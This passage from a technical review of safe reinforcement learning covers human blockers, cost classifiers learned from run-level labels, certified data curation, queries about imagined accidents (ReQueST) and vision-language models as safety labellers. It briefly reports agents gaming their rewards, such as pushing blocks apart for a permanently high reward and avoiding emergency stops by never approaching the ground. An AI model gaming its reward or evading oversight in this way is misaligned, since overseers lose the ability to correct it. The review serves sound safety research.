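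That is 110 days around the clock, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to train a network to recognise a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

A safer agent therefore gives its overseer worse data. In the original four hours or so, the overseer labeled about 20,000 frames and saw 120 violations. The careful agent would attempt an average of 0.2 violations in the same time, so the overseer's dataset would probably contain none. The penalties that come with blocking make the agent careful sooner.

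But even a careful agent needs its Blocker. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3 as it kept learning. An agent can go a long time without producing unsafe examples and then suddenly need a classifier that has learned from such examples.

The agent can also learn to avoid one group of violations in a way that keeps it from encountering the others. In Space Invaders, it starts on the left. When the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples from all three would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. This was easy, but it worked because they already knew where the missing violations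 were, which may not be possible in a more complicated environment.

Some dangers also come late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, 2017 algorithms might have needed 100 million frames to find all the places where a character could fall. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) likewise consider continuous human oversight infeasible, and ask people about imagined events instead.

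### The 2021 version with an ensemble and a world model

*Look Before You Leap* describes a later version of the scheme, tested on five simulated control tasks. It used the same labour formula and tried to reduce the ratio $\rho$ directly. During human oversight, the researchers hid the penalties from the agent so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and they sometimes started it near an obstacle. The only unsafe states were collisions with an obstacle or boundary, which a person could label in about 0.1 seconds. Oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot. On a physical robot, however, encouraging the agent to attempt more collisions would mean relying on the overseer to stop every one.

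The main technical change was to look several steps ahead. The method uses a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, and keeps several versions of it. Before each action, it imagines where the current policy would lead over the next few steps, and an ensemble of four classifiers scores each imagined step. If $\hat{B}_i(s_k^j)$ is the danger score that classifier $i$ gives to the state at step $k$ in world model $j$, the method computes

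$$p = \max_{k}\; \underset{i,\,j}{\text{mean}}\; \hat{B}_i(s_k^j)$$

and hands control to a planner if $p$ exceeds a threshold.

In one task, a heavy puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Its top speed is 0.025 units per step, and it can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs roughly $0.025^2 / (2 \times 0.002) \approx 0.16$ units to stop from top speed. A classifier that checks only the next step would detect the danger far too late. Ten steps at top speed cover 0.25 units, so a ten-step lookahead can detect it while the puck still has room to brake.

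An adapted version of the 2017 scheme prevented violations with a puck that could stop in a single step, but it was not reliable in the other four tasks. The new method reduced violations in all five, though it came close to zero only with the pucks. Both methods used the same classifiers, so the ensemble cannot explain this improvement. It came from the lookahead and perhaps from two other changes, a graded penalty near danger and a bonus for exploring safe but uncertain states.

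The blocking rule also makes limited use of the ensemble because it compares only the average score with a threshold, which was 0.96 for the pucks and 0.99 for the four-legged robot. If three classifiers give a state a score of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.8, the average is 0.95 and the rule lets the puck continue. One classifier that wrongly gives a dangerous state a low score can therefore prevent a block, even when the other three score it correctly. Using the highest of the four scores would reduce missed violations but cause more false alarms.

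### Later work on learning from interventions

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the overseer's work or get more out of each intervention, and it offers little direct evidence about rare violations. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent and trained language models to predict when the users would step in. About one in eight steps in the prediction data was an intervention, compared with one in 166 frames for the beginner in Pong. The researchers left out the group of users who rarely intervened, whose data would have been the most imbalanced. People stepped in mainly to correct mistakes or express preferences, such as for a brand of toothpaste, and only sometimes to prevent something irreversible.

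In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) let the agent decide when to ask for help. An expert watches the first two runs, and a network then learns to predict where the expert would intervene. At each state in the expert's demonstrations, the expert's action is labeled −1, and the agent's current action is labeled +1 if it differs enough from the expert's. As the agent's policy changes, the same recorded state can keep producing new examples of what not to do, which partly offsets the shortage of unsafe data.

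With 2,000 steps of expert involvement in a driving simulator, this agent completed 82% of its test drives. Two methods that asked for help when an ensemble of policies disagreed completed 58% and 60%. In one example, the ensemble's disagreement did not predict a safety violation when the car ahead turned suddenly. However, the experts were trained networks rather than people, and the study counted any state that called for sharp steering or braking as safety-critical. Such states are far more common than crashes. The method sets its threshold so that about 5% of the agent's recorded states would trigger a request for help. If violations occurred once in 100,000 steps, this threshold would produce around 5,000 requests for each violation and could still miss it.

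*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies each intervention to several predicted future states as well as the present one. This produces more examples of danger from the same human effort, but it assumes that the person would have made the same correction in all of those states, so predicting further ahead risks more wrong labels. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over and when to return control, with a person as a safety backstop.

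A record of interventions can also contain too little information about the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop that triggered when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid the stop stayed away from the ground altogether. They then kept the new policy close to an earlier one that already had some landing ability, and the resulting agent landed successfully. It also outperformed the stop-avoiding agent when the stops came late, failed to come, or came without cause. This is useful evidence about tolerating label errors, but the overseer was again simulated, and the method depends on having a reasonable policy to start from.

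Whether an overseer can ever stop watching is partly a mathematical question. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They proved that in general the agent must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The rate of questions can fall to zero if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Formally, let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For some constant $L$, any two situations $x$ and $x'$ must satisfy

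$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

In other words, advice given for one situation is at most slightly worse in a similar one. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Such an agent playing Road Runner would have asked for help the first time it went to the top of the screen, provided that its similarity measure classed that area as unfamiliar.

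*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall against the mentor over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n = 10$, the guaranteed average shortfall per step shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/22}$, so going from one step to a million would cut it by slightly less than half.

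## Cost functions learned from labels on whole trajectories

Labelling one frame may take less than a second, but a run can contain a thousand frames, so it is much quicker to watch the whole run and label it once. Suppose a robot has to stay at least a metre from a cliff and is too close for one of 500 steps. Labelling the run "unsafe" then also applies that label to 499 harmless steps. Working out which steps made the run unsafe is called credit assignment.

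### Blaming every step of an unsafe run

Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. The agent drives a batch of runs with its current policy, and an evaluator labels some of them. The method then trains a cost classifier on all the labels collected so far, uses the classifier's costs to improve the policy, and repeats the cycle. The evaluator can label a whole run or segments of it, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

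Let $p_t$ be the classifier's probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is $\prod_t p_t$. The natural loss is $-\ln \prod_t p_t$ for a safe segment and $-\ln\big(1-\prod_t p_t\big)$ for an unsafe one.

This loss works badly on long segments. If an untrained classifier gives each of 500 steps a 0.5 probability of being safe, it predicts that the whole segment is safe with probability $0.5^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. For an unsafe segment, that prediction is already almost perfect, so the classifier learns almost nothing about any step from the label. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

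They therefore replace the loss for an unsafe segment with

$$-\sum_t \ln(1-p_t),$$

which amounts to labelling every step in it unsafe. Training becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels, all of them in the same direction. A harmless step can appear in both safe and unsafe segments, but an unsafe step can never appear in a safe one. If a state and action appear $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the best prediction is

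$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+b},$$

and the cost is 1 when this falls below one half. A patch of grass that appears equally often in each run, in 30 safe runs and 70 unsafe ones, becomes a false alarm. A spot too close to the cliff has $g = 0$, so the classifier catches it.

From this, Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost never underestimates a policy's true expected cost, so any policy that stays within budget on the learned cost also does so on the true cost. The proof requires correct labels, an optimal classifier, and labeled data that include every state. At the unexplored northern edge, both counts are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the guarantee does not cover the states where optimistic extrapolation happens.

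Whole-run labels probably still change what a network predicts for unseen states. If half of the 500-step runs contain exactly one unsafe step, only 0.1% of steps are unsafe, but half of all steps are labeled "unsafe" because each step takes its run's label. The best prediction that ignores the input therefore rises from a 0.1% chance of a violation to 50%, which is the classifier's threshold. This protection depends on the agent breaking the rule often. As the policy improves and safe runs accumulate, the default prediction moves back towards "safe".

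### Asking about novel runs

To reduce labeling, the method shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough novel states. It converts each state into a short code, which similar states usually share, and counts a state as novel if its code has not yet appeared in the labeled data. The evaluator labels runs less often as the agent's behavior becomes more repetitive.

A common alternative is to request labels for the runs on which the classifier is least certain. But if the classifier gives the northern edge only a 1% chance of a violation, it is nearly certain about that edge, so this rule could skip the runs that most need a label. Choosing runs by novelty does not depend on the classifier's confidence. In two comparisons, with about 2,000 and 4,000 labeled runs, it did better than choosing at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier was also less accurate on novel runs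 than on familiar ones, which is the assumption behind the method.

The label still arrives after the run. If the robot explores the northern edge, the novelty rule makes it likely that someone will label what happened, but it doesn't stop the robot from going over. A later approach avoids this problem by asking questions about synthetic runs. The codes also have to be fine enough to distinguish a state at the edge from one a safe distance away.

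### What the labels achieved

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on eleven standard control tasks and three driving scenarios. In seven of the control tasks the budget was zero and each run of 500 or 1,000 steps received a single label. The table gives average results for six of them, with reward as a share of the best run by an agent that had the true cost function:

| Task | Labeled runs | Violations per 100 steps | Share of reference reward |
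|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1.9 | 80% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 0.01 | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 0.29 | 83% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 0.05 | 94% |

These results are good for so few labels, but the rules are simple: stay on one side of a line, stay between two lines, or keep below a speed limit. A classifier that finds the right threshold on one number will extrapolate well, and a cliff with an irregular edge would be a harder test.

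Whole-run labels were not enough for the other tasks. In Point Goal, where a robot has to avoid small obstacles, contact is so brief that labeling long segments led to severe overestimation. In the driving scenarios, an untrained car was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe. The researchers therefore used a label for every step in these seven tasks. Point Goal used 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that the overseer needed in Pong, labeling them all would take 73 days without breaks. A program generated the labels from the true cost function, so the experiments did not test the effect of human mistakes.

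The lost reward in Car Circle comes at least partly from false alarms. Raising the budget to compensate for them improved the agent's performance, but the safety proof holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

In one experiment relevant to unfamiliar states, Chirra and colleagues took cost functions learned with a simple robot called Point and used them, without new labels, to train Doggo, a robot with a different body. In the Circle task, Doggo broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, though it also earned less reward. The classifier's input covered only the robot's surroundings, not its motion, which is probably why it transferred.

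### Dividing the blame between steps

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, tries to give harmless steps in an unsafe run less of the blame. The evaluator reports only whether the run has stayed within some tolerance, which the method does not know. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, gives each step a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step $t$ is the product

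$$P_t = f_0 \times f_1 \times \dots \times f_t .$$

If four steps have factors of 1, 0.99, 0.2 and 1, the probability falls to 0.198, almost entirely because of the third step. Each step's cost is $-\ln f_t$, which gives 0, 0.01, 1.61 and 0. To require at least 90% acceptable runs, the method limits the total cost to $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

A harmless step can keep a factor near 1 even in an unsafe run, if similar steps are common in safe runs. This should reduce false alarms, but it probably also lowers the default cost of unfamiliar steps. Suppose again that half of the 500-step runs are unsafe, that each run has one label at the end, and that the network gives every step the same factor. The best factor is $0.5^{1/500} \approx 0.9986$, a cost of 0.0014 per step. Ten unfamiliar steps along the northern edge would add only 0.014 to the predicted cost, well within the budget. If each step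 were instead given its run's label, the network would predict a 50% chance that each step is unsafe. This comparison follows from the two losses, and neither set of experiments tested it.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 cost points per run. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all twelve, using between 2,627 and 8,832 labeled runs. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the limit, stayed within it on seven of the eight tasks where the two were compared. Its average cost was often far below the limit. In Walker2d, for example, it was 0.3, compared with 24.1 for TraCeS. This fits the method's tendency to overestimate cost, although it also earned more reward than TraCeS in Walker2d.

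These tests used more labels than the term "whole-run" suggests. A program issued a label every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks, and the network had already trained on a labeled dataset. With 5,000 runs labeled only at the end, TraCeS exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, and its average cost in HalfCheetah was 50.8. Wrong labels also worsened results in some tasks. In Hopper, with 1,000 labeled runs, flipping 5% of the labels raised the cost from 18.0 to 33.9.

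A small test did use a human evaluator, who labeled whether the simulated robot fell over in 100 HalfCheetah runs for each of three training attempts. Afterwards, 67% of TraCeS runs had no fall, compared with 50% for Chirra and colleagues' method, but the results varied too much between attempts to tell which method is better.

TraCeS uses uncertainty to select runs for labeling. Its network predicts a spread as well as a typical value for each step's cost, and the method selects the runs where the spread of the total is largest relative to its average. With 1,000 labeled runs, this kept all twelve tasks within the limit, while random selection failed in two. Random selection led to a lower cost in five of the other ten. Low and colleagues note that their measure is not the kind of epistemic uncertainty an ensemble provides. If the network is wrong about the northern edge, it could still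 predict a narrow spread there, and the method might then never select runs that reach it.

### When the recording stops at the violation

Both of these methods can request more labels as the policy changes. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* instead uses a fixed set of recordings, each cut off at its first violation. The researchers generated 5,000 runs of simulated highway driving and 5,000 of a robot arm reaching for a target. On the highway, a violation meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle. For the arm, it meant moving its hand into a spherical danger zone.

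The critic that predicted almost no cost next to other vehicles was trained on these highway recordings, with a cost of 1 at the stopping point and 0 everywhere else. Much of the data came from drivers trained to ignore safety, so violations were not especially rare. The critic failed because each unsafe run had only one nonzero label, however long the car had been in danger before it. A classifier trained with a loss designed for class imbalance did only slightly better, and detected danger only close to the stopping point.

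The proposed remedy trains a sequence model to predict, from the run so far, whether the whole run will be unsafe. If $\hat{C}_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, that step receives the change in the prediction as its cost:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \hat{C}_t - \hat{C}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{C}_{-1} = 0 .$$

Suppose the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9 as a car closes in on another, and then the recording stops. The three steps receive costs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the last step also gets the remaining 0.1, which brings the total to 1. Every run keeps its original total, so in theory the best policy under a given budget is the same, but the critic has many more nonzero costs to learn from.

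In the highway task, the new critic's predicted cost rose gradually as a car approached traffic. Violations fell by a factor of about five across the two tasks, with no statistically significant loss of reward. For each method, the researchers tried five budgets, trained three policies per budget and reported the one with the fewest violations, so a typical policy may do worse. The new method held up better than the alternatives when the researchers moved the stopping points by up to 15 steps or flipped the labels of 20% of the runs.

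Redistribution assigns the cost of a violation to earlier steps in the recorded trajectories that led to it. It cannot assign cost to a path to danger that is missing from the recordings, and it learns which situations tend to precede a violation without learning what causes it.

### Learning from a few bad runs

Sometimes the data consists of a small set of runs labeled bad, such as reported accidents, and a larger unlabeled set. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabeled ones for each of six tasks. The method draws a group of runs from each set and trains a cost function to give the bad group a higher average cost than the unlabeled group. The comparison works if the unlabeled group contains some good runs. If only 5% of unlabeled runs are good, a group of eight contains at least one about 34% of the time, and a group of 128 almost always does. The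 policy then imitates the unlabeled runs, giving more weight to those with a low estimated cost.

By the researchers' safety measure, the median result was 3.7 times better than the best alternative, but in one task, Point-Circle2, it was about eight times worse. The data were also unusually clear-cut. The bad runs came from the highest-cost quarter of the original collection and the good ones from the lowest-cost quarter, and in the walking task their average costs were 325 and 12. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows the unlabeled runs to have any level of cost and adds a cost critic. It reports a result nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative. Both methods imitate recorded behaviour, so the agent has less reason to seek out unfamiliar states than if it were only maximizing reward. If the agent does drift into those states, neither method has any evidence about them.

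### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a small random sample to check the data before any policy learns from them. A network first learns from judgments about which of two short clips is safer, then scores every run. The method keeps the highest-scoring runs for the policy to imitate. Separately, a labeler records whether each of 200 runs, drawn at random from the whole dataset, went over its cost budget. A statistical test certifies the selection if few of the checked runs in it went over budget.

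The guarantee is that

$$\Pr[\text{certified and more than a share } \alpha \text{ unsafe}] \le \delta ,$$

and the main experiments set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Suppose the selection is the top 15% of a large dataset, so that about 30 of the 200 checked runs fall inside it. The test then certifies it only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. With five, a selection that is really more than a quarter unsafe would pass too often.

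The method certified the data in four of fifteen tasks and fell back on an uncertified selection in the rest. Policies trained on the selected data kept within the cost budget in twelve of the fifteen tasks. A different algorithm had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data. When trained on the certified selections from the four tasks, it kept within the budget in all 36 runs. As in most of these studies, the judgments came from the benchmark's own cost function.

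A certificate of this kind covers the share of unsafe runs in one finite selection, not the policy trained on it, and up to a quarter of the selected runs may still be unsafe. In the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, which would have met the target, although the selection was not certified. The policy's average cost was still 59 against a budget of 20. Training sets with no over-budget runs also produced policies that exceeded the budget in three of twenty tasks.

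A random sample of the recordings cannot include a place that none of them reached. If the robot never drove north, even a perfect certificate gives no information about the northern edge, and a small error in imitation could take the robot there. Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies directly by counting how many runs went over budget. This covers the states a policy visits during the test, but it requires letting the robot drive first.

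## Asking people to label imagined accidents

A person can recognise a picture of a robot going over a cliff even if no robot has ever gone over one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this ability in a labelling method called ReQueST. The method learns a world model from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate situations for a person to judge. The person could therefore label situations at the northern edge of the plateau before the robot ever drives there.

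### How ReQueST chooses its questions

The method starts with recordings from the real environment, which the agent can gather by acting at random. A network learns from them how likely each starting state is, and how likely each next state is after a given action. Multiplying these gives the likelihood of a whole trajectory:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Labelling then proceeds in rounds. The method synthesises a few trajectories, and a person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers trains on all the labels so far, and its average probabilities determine the predicted reward:

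$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c .$$

In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 20% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being neutral therefore has a predicted reward of −2. The "unsafe" output acts as a cost classifier inside a reward function. The rounds continue until the person is satisfied with the reward model, and the agent then uses both models to plan its real actions.

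To synthesise a trajectory, the method solves

$$\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

$J$ scores how useful the person's labels would be, and $\log p(\tau)$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises trajectories to which the world model assigns low probability. Suppose that driving over the northern edge has $J = 10$ and $\log p = -40$, while stopping short of it has $J = 4$ and $\log p = -5$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 6 and 3.5, so the person sees the fall. With $\lambda = 1$ they are −30 and −1, so the person sees the robot stop.

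Each round can use four versions of $J$. One looks for uncertainty, which it measures by how far the $m$ classifiers' predictions differ from their average. For a single step, the disagreement is

$$u = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, \bar{p}) + \dots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})}{m},$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of classifier $i$, $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The trajectory's score is the average of $u$ over its steps. Another version is the total predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model may be wrong to approve. Its negative brings up behaviour that the model predicts to be bad. The remaining version rewards novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories that the person has already labeled.

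These searches find different errors. If every classifier in the ensemble labels the northern edge safe, nothing directs the search for uncertainty there. The search for low reward isn't directed there either, because it goes where the model already predicts danger. The searches for novelty and high reward can both reach the edge. The high-reward search is especially useful because it looks for places the learned function wrongly labels safe, as the agent will later, but at this stage a person can correct the error before anything falls.

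The low-reward queries help mainly by adding unsafe examples to the training data, which balances the classes. Reddy and colleagues do not regard them as a measure of how informative a label would be. In Car Racing, a top-down video game where leaving the road is unsafe, removing these queries hurt performance more than removing any other kind, because unsafe states were rare unless deliberately sought. Low-reward queries can therefore turn a little knowledge of a danger into many labeled examples, but only after another kind of query has found the danger.

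### A trap that the agent never visited

The clearest safety test used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent always started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right corner and had to go around the trap to reach the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two ways of collecting labels from real movement on the map. One let the agent follow its current reward model, and the other moved it at random. With either method, the reward model failed to recognise any unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, even though the agent never visited an unsafe state while learning the reward. The agent then avoided the trap completely.

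The early queries show the reward model extrapolating optimistically. The first demonstrations contained neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The model extended this trend, so its first high-reward queries landed in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The labels corrected the mistake. Later, the low-reward queries gathered inside the trap and the uncertain ones around its boundary, which helped the model learn the trap's shape.

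However, this was close to a best case. The user was a program with access to the true reward, and the researchers built the task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap. They also wrote the movement rule by hand and set $\lambda = 0$. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, although the real agent could cross only a hundredth of the map's width per step. Labelling points chosen at random from the whole map also worked, but more slowly, so much of the advantage in this test came from being able to ask about any point. When the final test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse.

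Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that when a task needs a learned world model, an agent may enter unsafe states while gathering the first recordings to train it. They argue that one world model can serve many later tasks, which spreads that risk across them, and suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

### Real people and a cliff in three dimensions

The arena without walls, where a conventional agent fell more than 900 times, comes from a test of ReQueST with human labels. Rahtz and colleagues trained a world model on about 10 million video frames from their contractors' 160 hours of careful exploration. Labelling the imagined scenes took only 10 more hours. For each 50-frame clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Another 200 came from searches for high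 and low predicted reward, the only two versions of $J$ used.

The agent trained this way ate two of the three apples on average, compared with three for the conventional agent and one for an agent that moved at random. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional reinforcement learning. All of these events were mistakes that contractors made during exploration. Compared with having a person watch every action in real time, the scheme shifts most of the human work from judging danger to supplying the world model with ordinary experience.

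Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The agent was about as safe as before. This is the most encouraging result for the problem of missing violations, but it depends on what the contractors had to recognise. Their instructions were to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. A world model that has seen the edge only from a safe distance can probably still generate images of it getting closer, and the contractors can label those images unsafe without seeing a fall. The porcelain cup held above a stone floor has no similar gradual approach to danger for the model to generate.

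In a second set of arenas, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and touching them was the violation. The conventional agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and barely did the task. Only the agents trained with ReQueST could collect apples, although they touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid. Removing the unsafe recordings again made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

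The curves also helped with another kind of rare event, the agent eating an apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed this, so a version with simple good, neutral and unsafe labels had almost no good examples and barely managed to eat one apple. For the main version, the researchers filled 30% of each training batch with frames near a hazard and 40% with frames near an apple.

The way Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings would not carry over to a dangerous setting. They found that the reward model's error on held-out labels poorly predicted how well the agent would behave, so they tested agents in the actual arena, which they note would not be possible in the real world. The world model was not accurate enough to test the agents in instead.

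### Dangers that the model cannot draw

A person's label for an imagined accident is useful only if the picture resembles what would happen. This was never a problem on the square map, because any two coordinates are a valid position and the simulated user knew what was there. A model that generates video, however, has to learn from its data what a danger looks like.

If no recording shows anything like a cliff, a trajectory that goes over one has a very low $p(\tau)$, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the search away from it. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the search move further from the data, but the images may become unreadable. The method had to stay closest to its recordings in Car Racing, the more realistic of its two navigation tasks. Reddy and colleagues found that even high values of $\lambda$ produced incomprehensible clips there, so they had to start each query from a real recorded state and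 add further restrictions. The agent did best when every clip followed the world model's own predictions.

In the imagined clips of the arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. If a red block was out of view in the first frame, the world model could place it somewhere arbitrary, so the researchers chose starting positions from which the blocks were more likely to be visible. A label on an invented block can correctly describe the clip but not the real arena. The opposite error, showing safe ground where there is really a drop, is harder to notice because the clip looks normal.

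The contractors also had to draw a score of 0, the same as for looking at a wall, whenever a clip was too blurry to follow. If dangerous scenes are blurrier because the world model has seen fewer of them, this instruction adds neutral labels where unsafe ones are missing. Rahtz and colleagues did not test for this. Letting people skip such clips would avoid the wrong labels but still leave the danger unlabeled.

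Large video models may relax the limit because they learn from far more than one robot's recordings. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model fine-tuned only on successful robot demonstrations that still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of a target or drifting away after contact. Such task failures may be easier to depict than a serious accident. Written records can describe accidents that no robot has recorded. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) used reports of real injuries to generate videos for testing whether AI models notice danger.

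*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used generated video to look for unsafe behaviour in an existing robot policy. The researchers used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a robot's workspace. A version of Google's video model Veo, fine-tuned on robot data, then predicted what would happen as the policy acted. People scored the resulting videos. In one, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

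Those matches are good evidence that the model can depict some dangers correctly. They don't show how many it misses, because the researchers recreated only scenes that already looked unsafe on video. The clips lasted only eight seconds, and the model had trouble with physical contact, especially with small objects. In one clip, a new object appeared as the gripper touched another. Many safety rules concern contact, so this weakness matters more here than it would for judging whether a scene looks realistic.

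### Driving into danger on purpose

Synthesising queries also takes a lot of computing time. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user, each 50-step clip took over three minutes to generate. The best reward model needed 75 clips, or about 242 minutes of waiting. As an alternative, they let a person drive inside the world model and visit dangerous places deliberately. Ten short drives took five minutes in total and produced more varied clips.

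With the same kind of labels, the human drives led to somewhat better driving, although the difference was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$). They did not change how often the agent left the road. Safety improved when the researchers also changed the questions, asking people whether each of two clips was safe. If only one was safe, the method recorded a preference of 1 for it. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, and the method recorded a weaker preference of 0.75.

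The reward model predicts the probability that a person prefers the first clip from the difference between the clips' total rewards, $\Delta$. To match a recorded preference $\mu$, it needs

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 0.75$ this is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. For $\mu = 1$ it is infinite, so training keeps pushing the safe clip's reward further above the unsafe one's. After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the agent left the road significantly less often than agents trained on plain preferences. It also earned less reward, partly because it slowed down on bends.

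Two people were given 600 of these comparisons, and 325 involved at least one unsafe clip, so deliberate driving had removed the shortage of unsafe examples. But both people skipped 172 comparisons, or 29%, because the images contained errors or the answer was unclear. When both answered a comparison with an unsafe clip, they disagreed only about 2% of the time, though this figure excludes the cases that were hardest to judge. In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the answers about unsafe clips. The agent was somewhat robust to error rates up to 10%, but its safety broke down beyond 15%.

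The world model could produce the unsafe clips because its training data showed the grass beside the road. That data came from 600 recorded drives, including some deliberate violations. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that such data should contain past failures or controlled substitutes, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. Human drivers can also explore only the dangers they think of. ReQueST's clips covered a few kinds of situation that the human drives missed. The researchers consider these probably too rare to be a priority, but rare situations may be the important ones for a cost function. They suggest following the human drives with a few rounds of automatic search when there is enough computing power.

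### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could label far more scenes than a person could. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one to score recorded driving scenes from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal), based on the camera image and the car's speed. A world model then learned to predict these scores in imagined futures. This avoids asking the vision-language model about blurry generated images, but it also means that model never labels an imagined accident. If the recordings contain no accidents, the world model's scores for imagined accidents are extrapolations.

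Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested how well such models recognise violations. They created robot manipulation scenes in a physics simulator and gave eleven models a rule such as avoiding a particular object. A violation was any disturbance of that object, including a nudge from something else that the robot had moved. The test contained 250 unsafe scenes and 250 safe ones. Six of the results were:

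| Model | Violations caught | Safe scenes labeled safe |
|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but missed 44% of the violations. Several models labeled almost everything safe, even though half of the scenes were unsafe. The model that caught the most violations also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe scenes. The task may have been harder than it sounds, because each model saw the scene at a single moment, and an object that has moved slightly can look normal in a still image. Newer models may do better.

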